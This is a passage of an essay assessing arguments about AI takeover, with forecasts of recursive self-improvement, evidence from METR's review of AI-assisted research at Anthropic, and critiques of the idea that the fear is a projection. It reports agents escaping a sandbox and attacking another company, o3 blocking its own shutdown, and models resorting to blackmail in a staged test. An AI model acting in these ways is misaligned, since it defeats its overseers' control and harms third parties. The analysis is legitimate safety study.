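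Another critic doubted that the graphics card would have enough memory. The brain has an estimated 100 trillion connections between its cells. If a neural network needs one weight for each connection, and each weight takes up one byte, the network needs 100 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes, so just holding the network would take around 3,000 cards. Byrnes could reply that a good algorithm needs far fewer weights than the brain has connections, but nobody knows how many weights are needed per connection.

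Others doubted his timing. They saw no reason to expect a better method within ten years if language models stall, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for much longer without finding its algorithm. One reader answered that experiments have become cheap. A training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. But this reader did not think cheap computing alone would raise the chance of a new method within ten years above about 25 per cent.

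Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had already found such a valuable algorithm. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a $1 million prize, though its proof might be simple. Claude has since reportedly helped to prove it. The example still shows that people can miss a valuable idea for a very long time, but Claude's reported role counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models will help to find the new method only as search engines and programming tools do.

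### What more scale and reinforcement have achieved

Researchers who expect current methods to suffice can point to those methods' record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares how well different curves predict later results on four measures of AI ability. Three of the four showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Epoch AI attributes the speedup to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length.

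Reinforcement learning bears on Byrnes's claim that human knowledge limits language models, because it can reward a correct answer that no person knows, as long as something can check it. A computer can verify a new proof, a laboratory can test a new drug, and a market can reward a new product, though drugs and products take much longer to test. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that models trained this way can go beyond existing knowledge in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check.

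METR tracks AI progress using a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR initially found that this horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

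When the longest horizon was 12 hours, it was already close to the maximum METR could measure, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, because long tasks are expensive to create and check. The latest values could therefore be much too high or much too low. A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a person. Part of the rapid growth may come from companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing that at the same rate once reinforcement learning already uses a large share.

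### Present models as researchers

The difference between today's AI and a new kind of system matters much less if today's AI can help invent the new kind. A model with neither the ability nor the inclination to take over might still do the research that leads to a model with both. The strong form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new method by themselves, but says he is not sure he would care if they did, because he is worried about what happens after it is found.

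The companies report that a weaker form is well under way. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under human supervision. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong.

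Nobody outside Anthropic had audited the June figures, which came out days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but called this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was making the company's staff work four times as fast, but said that such a speedup would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

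### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published the assessment on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the main conclusions.

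The main public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. People still directed the research, and AI mostly sped it up by assisting them.

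Part of the acceleration is visible only inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that, because it included these newer models, METR's figure was higher than the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic had published.

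Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treats a model's overall ability as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two to four without extra growth in compute means that methods must contribute three, which is triple their earlier rate. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, progress on methods has to be 2.5 times as fast.

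Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two are equally important, so that

progress on methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

To triple progress with the same computing power, a company needs nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She imagines every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

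In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, surprisingly close to her estimate. But Infobae reports that METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. Someone who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible can also reverse her argument and conclude that overall progress has not doubled.

### Doubts about the doubling

The estimate depends partly on which models are compared. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, which may mean that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, but by different reasoning. He thinks Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would produce a single jump in ability, and that the trend without that jump is less steep.

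Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the main part Anthropic had allowed it to publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate, to avoid helping competitors speed up. METR admitted that this left the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR would like, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret some of the hidden data.

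KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a motive to look fast, but it also had a reason to report a low figure, because it had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI doubled its rate of progress. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic concedes in its latest share filing that it has now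 crossed the threshold.

METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of these limits had changed several times. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

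### Sceptical claims that remain

These results show that several claims are out of date. Language models can stay on track through long programming tasks, and they have contributed to mathematical results that no person had reached. Newport's complaint that people discuss self-improvement without technical detail is also out of date, since METR based its estimate on training records, test scores and staffing data. But METR's finding is about people working faster with AI, so Newport could still be right that AI won't make the discoveries that superintelligence requires.

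The remaining doubts are mostly about learning and judgement outside the tasks used in training. Current models do most of their learning before release, and their weights then normally stay fixed. An agent can keep notes about a job, but it does not steadily improve with experience as a new employee does. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a restaurant. A person who wants to run one starts and learns from mistakes. To prepare a language model to do the same work, he expects developers to collect thousands of emails and files from successful owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. That is slow and expensive, and suitable data may not exist. Some of his readers saw no real difference, because AI systems could eventually gather the data and build the simulations themselves, and would then have the skill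 whether or not they had learned it as a person would.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers in September what technical problem might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that models might excel at everything people turn into a test but fail to generalize to the real world, and that continual learning might remain unsolved. He thought this unlikely, since reinforcement learning already produces some generalization. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to weak judgement and poor self-checking. He said that each new model amazes users but starts to feel dumb after a month or so. A model that writes far more code than a person does not make that person 100 times as productive, because the tasks it does badly slow down the rest of the work. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought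 the answer depended on how far current training methods are from the best learning algorithm a chip could run.

METR's findings do little to resolve these doubts, because it mostly measured performance on tasks with clear answers. Such tests can also miss progress. METR observed that scores on mathematics tests were not rising much faster than before, even as AI was helping to solve famous open problems.

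### Forecasts and their conditions

Much of the disagreement about dates depends on whether faster research keeps making research faster. Suppose two years' worth of progress now takes 12 months, and each later step of the same size takes half as long as the one before. The next three steps take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so eight years' worth of progress arrives in under two years. If instead ideas get harder to find and each step takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the same progress takes more than five years. METR's data cover too short a period to show which pattern will hold.

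Erdil calls the fast case a software-only singularity. AI systems would keep finding much better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, and might make ten years of progress in six months. In the November interview, Patel recorded his odds and Kokotajlo's. Christiano had given his own eleven days earlier, as a private citizen, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

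| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | Developers do not slow down |
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | None reported |
| Kokotajlo | Software-only singularity within about three years | Over 50% | None reported |
| Erdil | Software-only singularity within about three years | 10–20% | None reported |
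| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly over 50% | None reported |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 | None reported |

Erdil's figures are lower, but he still gives a sudden explosion of ability at least a one in ten chance by the end of 2029, so he does not side with Newport. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan in either case. The forecasts are not independent, because several of the forecasters have read the same partly hidden evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong, and he moved towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years.

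Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go at full speed without precautions. If such a takeover would require superintelligence, his figures imply a more than 30 per cent chance that superintelligence built at full speed within the year would take over. Shlegeris thinks superintelligence built that way probably would take over.

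Some predictions for 2027 are easy to check. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, but he gives only slightly better than even odds of fully automated research that year, so its absence would not refute him.

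## The charge that the fear is a projection

Critics often call the fear of an AI takeover a projection, but the word covers two complaints. One is that people assume an intelligent machine would have a primate's desires, such as for status and submissive rivals. The other is that people extrapolate from today's AI systems, treating their gains and faults as early stages of a superintelligence. The first complaint is about motives and the second is about forecasting, so a good answer to one may not address the other.

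### Dominance as a product of evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker said in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*). He explained why in a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Human intelligence came from natural selection, which is competitive, so in people it comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker thinks people have mistaken this combination for intelligence itself.

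The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are among the cleverest animals, yet they live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they did not evolve, and that the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

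In October, after the attack on Hugging Face, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun remained unworried. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blames such incidents on test environments, or sandboxes, that failed to contain the agents. El Destape's *Está delirando* adds that he thinks the agents did what people had designed them to do.

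Nothing known about the July attack suggests that the agents had a lust for power, so LeCun is right about that. But a leak explains only how they got out, not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. OpenAI had not asked for that attack, and the agents' interest in how the test was scored was enough to cause it.

### Seeking power without a drive for it

The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a drive. Omohundro's robot resists shutdown only because it can't play chess once it is off. A planner has a reason to seek control whenever more control would serve its goal, even without an urge like the one a bull may need before it uses its horns. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were surprised that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

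Pinker, Zador and LeCun accept one premise of the argument they reject, which is that intelligence can serve any goal. If it can, it can serve a harmful one, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The two sides still disagree about how reliably people can choose the goal.

In his 2019 essay, Pinker also considered a machine with no urge to dominate, which might flood a town because it was told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He called such stories self-refuting because they depend on engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and on an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request.

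His point about misunderstanding fails because a system can understand a request without being motivated to follow it. The July agents, for instance, went ahead with an attack that many of them had called unethical.

His point about the engineers depends on how careful AI companies are, and he has changed his mind about that. Pinker (2026) addressed *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* to a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a debate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He still thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints.

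### Motives from human text or from selection

Another reply accepts that the human drive to dominate came from evolution. Language models did not evolve, but they learn from human writing, which is full of ambition and rivalry. Amodei worries that a model could absorb a power-hungry personality this way. The idea that such a model would have human-like motives is therefore a hypothesis about its training, which researchers can test. This reply would not apply to Byrnes's brain-like AGI. The case that it is dangerous has to rest on its reward and on instrumental convergence.

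Selection might also act on AI systems themselves. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) describe the optimists' view that intelligent aliens might be selfish because they evolved, while minds that people build have no reason to be. Boudry explains in a summary of the same title that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had challenged this view by predicting that natural selection would act on AI too. Boudry had always assumed that selection was the most plausible source of selfishness, so he and Friederich looked at whether they could refute the prediction.

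Which traits become common among AI systems depends on what makes one system spread at the expense of another. If customers choose between systems, they will tend to favour useful and obedient ones. If systems copy themselves and the copies vary, the best copiers will become common whether or not they are useful to people.

### Heylighen on where values come from

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel develops the evolutionary argument most fully, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself, and natural selection has given it many built-in tests for what helps or harms it. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. An AI system has no such need to maintain itself. Heylighen says that if its electricity failed, it would stop without trying to restore the supply. It gets its goals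 from users, and people select it for usefulness, which tends to make it servile.

Heylighen makes an exception for agents that can replicate on their own. If their copies varied, selection could favour those that spread fastest, and the agents might come to compete with people for electricity. He therefore does think the danger requires a different kind of system, one that differs in how it reproduces. Developers might not need a new training method to build one, since a program that can rent computers and run copies of itself could use an ordinary language model.

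The shutdown tests are evidence against his claim that other AI systems have no reason to protect themselves. OpenAI's o3 blocked its own shutdown when it still had maths problems to finish, and finishing them was reason enough without a survival instinct. People also gave Omohundro's robot its goal, so the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a machine choosing its own goals.

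### The frame problem

Heylighen also argues that no real intelligence could be the single-minded optimiser that Bostrom imagined. The number of ways events could unfold grows exponentially with the number of steps. In his example, a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could unfold in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, ways. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible versions. No computer could evaluate them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything and focus on what is relevant.

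Living things use their values to narrow down the possibilities they consider. Language models do it by learning from human text which continuations are plausible, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values in the process. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human bodies as raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a sensible next step. If developers forced it to care only about paperclips, it would lose this filter and have too many possibilities to consider. It could never even list all the obstacles to its goal, which would include hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence both fail for real intelligence.

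Pinker, Zador and LeCun agree with Heylighen that AI is unlikely to want to dominate people, but their reasons contradict Heylighen's. They say that intelligence can serve any goal, while Heylighen says that it can't work without values of its own.

Chess is also a poor example for Heylighen's argument. AlphaZero plays superbly without examining 10^88 games because it learned which moves deserve attention, with winning as its only aim. So an intelligent system does need a filter, but it can acquire one by pursuing a single goal. Heylighen could reply that the world is much more open than a chessboard, and that only human text has so far provided a broad enough filter. That is a serious point about today's methods, but it doesn't rule out other filters.

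The list of obstacles proves less than he thinks. Human conquerors faced the same endless possibilities and dealt with problems as they arose, without first listing them all. His numbers rule out a perfect optimiser, but an AI takeover would require only enough skill to defeat the people trying to prevent it.

Training on human text filters out less criminal behavior than Heylighen expects. He reasons that published writing usually condemns crime, so a model is unlikely to continue a text with a criminal plan. But people also write a great deal about how crimes happen, and models resorted to blackmail in an office scenario that Anthropic staged. Heylighen mentions blackmail as something an over-helpful AI might try, and expects developers to prevent it with further training.

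### Rao's two complaints

Venkatesh Rao's GPT-3-era essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* combines the complaints about motives and forecasting. Rao accepts ordinary fears about AI, such as misread X-rays, killer drones and trading programs that lose billions. But he thinks the fear of superintelligence comes from crediting machines with "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves but can't define, such as consciousness, intention and general intelligence.

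Rao sets two conditions for taking that fear seriously. First, the machine must have experiences of its own, or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there must be something it is like to be the machine. Second, those experiences must give it a better grip on reality than people have. Rao complains that nearly everyone argues about the second condition and skips the first. He thinks GPT-3 fails the first because it learned from a junk heap of internet data, whereas an infant learns from a world it can see and touch. He considers a robot with a body more promising, but he thinks a machine worth fearing in this way is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

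However, the argument for AI takeover doesn't require AI to have subjective experience. People can predict that Stockfish will win at chess without knowing what it is like to be Stockfish. One reader asked Rao about a future AI, trained in robot bodies, that could make plans, invent things and recover from setbacks. The reader asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build it, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. The reader doubted all three, and a theory of experience would not obviously support any of them.

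Rao objects to measuring intelligence by how far ahead a system looks. A Go program looks further ahead than a person does, and people imagine a superintelligence that does so in everything. Rao replies that, by this measure, a printed bus timetable thinks 1,000 moves ahead. He is right that one score can't establish general intelligence. But unlike a timetable, an agent tries another route when it meets an obstacle.

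### Louadi's check against the record

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis examines two works from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. El Louadi divides their argument into three steps: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to be lethally misaligned. He compares each step with the record of 2023–2025 and finds none of the required events.

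No AI system had kept improving itself without human help, and people had devised every major design advance. Yearly spending on research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Louadi took this as a sign of diminishing returns. He also found no sudden bend in the scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's errors to the computing power and data used in training. He claimed that the rate of catastrophic misalignment failures had fallen by orders of magnitude year after year.

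Some of this evidence was weak even in 2025. Scores on MMLU can't exceed 100, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. A model that improves from 80 to 90 has halved its errors, and halving them again would add only five points. Louadi calculated the line in his graph of smooth progress by putting the growth in computing power into a scaling law, not by plotting test results, so it could not have shown AI starting to improve itself. He gives no source for the fall in catastrophic failures, and a review he quotes on self-improvement, "McKenzie et al. (2025)", is missing from his list of references. The lack of an intelligence explosion by November 2025 also could not refute a scenario set in 2027.

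Louadi acknowledges that his data don't rule out later acceleration. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) was bolder, saying that scaling up training had hit a wall and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings accepted that misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but its main reassurance was that people had plenty of time.

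### Extinction and dependence on people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked how an AI could physically cause human extinction. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI was doing none of these. It depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence, they argued, would presumably see this and protect humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

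An AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran automatically. Richards and colleagues expected that to take a long time, because robotics advances more slowly than software. Each major step would also give people a chance to see the danger and intervene. They did not rule out extinction, but thought it too unlikely to be a global priority.

An AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it would soon kill everyone, but a takeover doesn't require extinction. People depend on wheat and grow vast amounts of it, but they still control it. An AI that needed human workers might likewise keep them alive and make them work for it. The essay also predicts that AI and humans will evolve to cooperate, as many species have. But if evolution is a poor guide to machines' goals, as Zador and LeCun argue, it gives no more reason to expect cooperation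 than rivalry.

### The premises in late 2026

Several of these arguments rest on factual claims that later events have tested.

| Premise | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cannot reason in abstract steps | Pinker | Failed: models reached gold-medal level on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 |
| No AI program has made a move towards taking over the lab | Pinker | Doubtful: agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, though apparently not to control people |
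| AI agents are nowhere near doing AI research | Brookings | Failed: Claude reportedly does about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under supervision |
| Progress is slowing, or at least not speeding up | Brookings, *Humanity in the Age of AI* | Failed on most measures: Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four |
| No AI improves itself without people directing the work | *Humanity in the Age of AI* | Holds: METR found that AI mostly assists human researchers |
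| No misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe | *Humanity in the Age of AI* | Holds: the July attack did real but limited harm |
| AI cannot maintain itself without human labour | Richards and colleagues | Holds: robots that fold laundry at human speed are still a forecast for 2027 |
| People will see the danger coming | Richards and colleagues | Mixed |

The premises that failed were mostly about what software could do and how soon, while those that still hold are about AI acting without people, especially in the physical world. An AI that can't run a power station without people still has a strong reason to keep them alive, but it may already be able to help design its successor.

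The record on warnings is mixed because OpenAI noticed some of the signs before the July attack without understanding what they meant. But Richards and colleagues had more visible checkpoints in mind, and an automated chip factory would be harder to overlook than a message board inside a test.

### Who each charge fits

A critic can't consistently accuse the same person of fearing a machine unlike any that exists and of basing that fear on existing machines. The two charges fit different people. Omohundro and Bostrom published their main arguments before modern chatbots existed, so they could not have based their fear on those systems. A critic can still accuse them of giving machines human motives, though they tried to avoid assuming any. Kokotajlo and Christiano rely much more on recent trends and incidents, so a critic can fairly challenge their forecasting, but not accuse them of projecting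 alpha-male psychology onto machines.

Pinker's letter illustrates the mismatch. According to IT之家, it criticised the paperclip maximiser for confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. But in *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, the trouble comes from training that rewards success. Louadi makes the opposite mistake by treating that scenario and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a single argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think the good behaviour of weak systems reveals little about strong ones, so evidence that today's models flatter people does little to refute them. That evidence is a fairer reply when they cite today's misbehaviour to support their case.

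Rao avoids the contradiction by applying each charge to a different part of the fear. On his account, people infer the machine's growing ability from test scores but project their own motives onto it. He could be right about the source of one belief and wrong about the other.

Ball separately complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction. Louadi similarly calls the story a distraction from the power of a few companies. Those companies may well benefit from it, but they could benefit just as easily whether it is true or false.

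The charges also have different implications for whether catastrophe requires a new kind of system. If Pinker and LeCun are right about motives, even a vastly more capable AI would have no urge to dominate unless it evolved one or people gave it one. The complaint about forecasting is less reassuring in the long run, because it is only a claim that present systems are not yet on the way to superintelligence. Brookings' claim about AI research was out of date little more than a year after it was published.

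## Catastrophes that need no new kind of system

Pinker doubts that a machine would want to dominate anyone, but he takes bioterrorism and cyberattacks seriously. These views are consistent because the malice in a terrorist attack comes from a person. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise gives little credence to claims that AI may soon act on its own motives, but grants that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage". An AI catastrophe could therefore begin with a murderer or a would-be dictator. It could also happen without any particular person starting it, if companies and governments made a long series of reasonable decisions that left people with less and less influence.

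### Help for a would-be bioterrorist

AI might help someone who wants to start a pandemic but lacks the training. The attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment and do delicate work by hand, while the system would have to explain the science, plan the work and diagnose mistakes. Leading models already beat experts on written tests of this knowledge, and AI companies and governments have named biology as one of the most important emerging risks to study. But these tests don't measure whether an attacker could use a model's answers to get results in a laboratory.

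*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether novices can do that. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

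Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

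Models seemed to help with parts of the work. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with models than without got that far. In the group with models, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

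This result is mildly reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or late-2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, participants in the trial didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory.

The risk also depends on how many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people would attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 per cent. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that rises to 2.8 per cent. If instead ten times as many people try because AI has convinced them that an attack is feasible, it rises to about 18 per cent. So it may matter that people in the trial who had access to models were more likely to begin a task.

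### Defences outside the model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that refusals will always be a brittle defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A criminal who wants to trick a company's staff out of their passwords might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email. Each request looks like ordinary marketing, and only the criminal's own software combines the results into an attack.

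Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely mainly on defences that act later in an attack, such as email filters and browser warnings. For biology, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, recommends better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, tracking access to dangerous substances, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would work just as well against an attacker who did not use AI.

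Hacking requires no laboratory or dangerous materials, so there are fewer places to stop it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), the two called cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. They admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and thought it plausible, though uncertain, that better agents would help attackers more than defenders.

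Defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and can use AI to find weaknesses first. Free automated tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and they became a standard part of defence. But the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most cybercriminals find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. That difficulty would not deter someone who wanted to cut off a city's electricity.

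### Dictatorship with obedient machines

Carlsmith's APS systems plan and have strategic awareness, but people can supply both. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no goals and no understanding of power. People spent years planning the operation and choosing its target. A small group could direct far more capable AI in the same way against rivals, foreign governments or its own population. Nielsen raises this kind of worry about a perfectly obedient system in the wrong hands.

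To keep power, the group would need AI that could replace the people a ruler normally depends on. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak plans and engineers can go on strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the regimes behind history's worst atrocities relied on people. This left people with some influence, and those regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Present AI could probably do much of a dictator's surveillance and paperwork, but little of the physical work.

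A small group's attempt to stage a coup with AI could fail in several ways. The members would have to gain control of the AI, communicate with each other and make many strategic decisions, all of which could leave traces. They could also direct only a limited number of systems, because a small group has limited attention. Giving the AI more independence would solve that problem, but the group would then have to trust the AI's motives. Rivals with similar AI might resist. Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup, though anyone who controlled a model's weights could try to train the refusal away.

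Attempts to prevent other AI catastrophes can make a coup more likely. Governments can make misuse by outsiders harder by allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI, but this gives more power to those companies or whoever controls them. Letting everyone have powerful AI reduces that concentration but also gives terrorists access to it. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges this tension and favours wide access. However, it excludes military AI, which includes some of the uses most relevant to a coup, because the subject involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment.

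### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe a catastrophe that involves no plot and no sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

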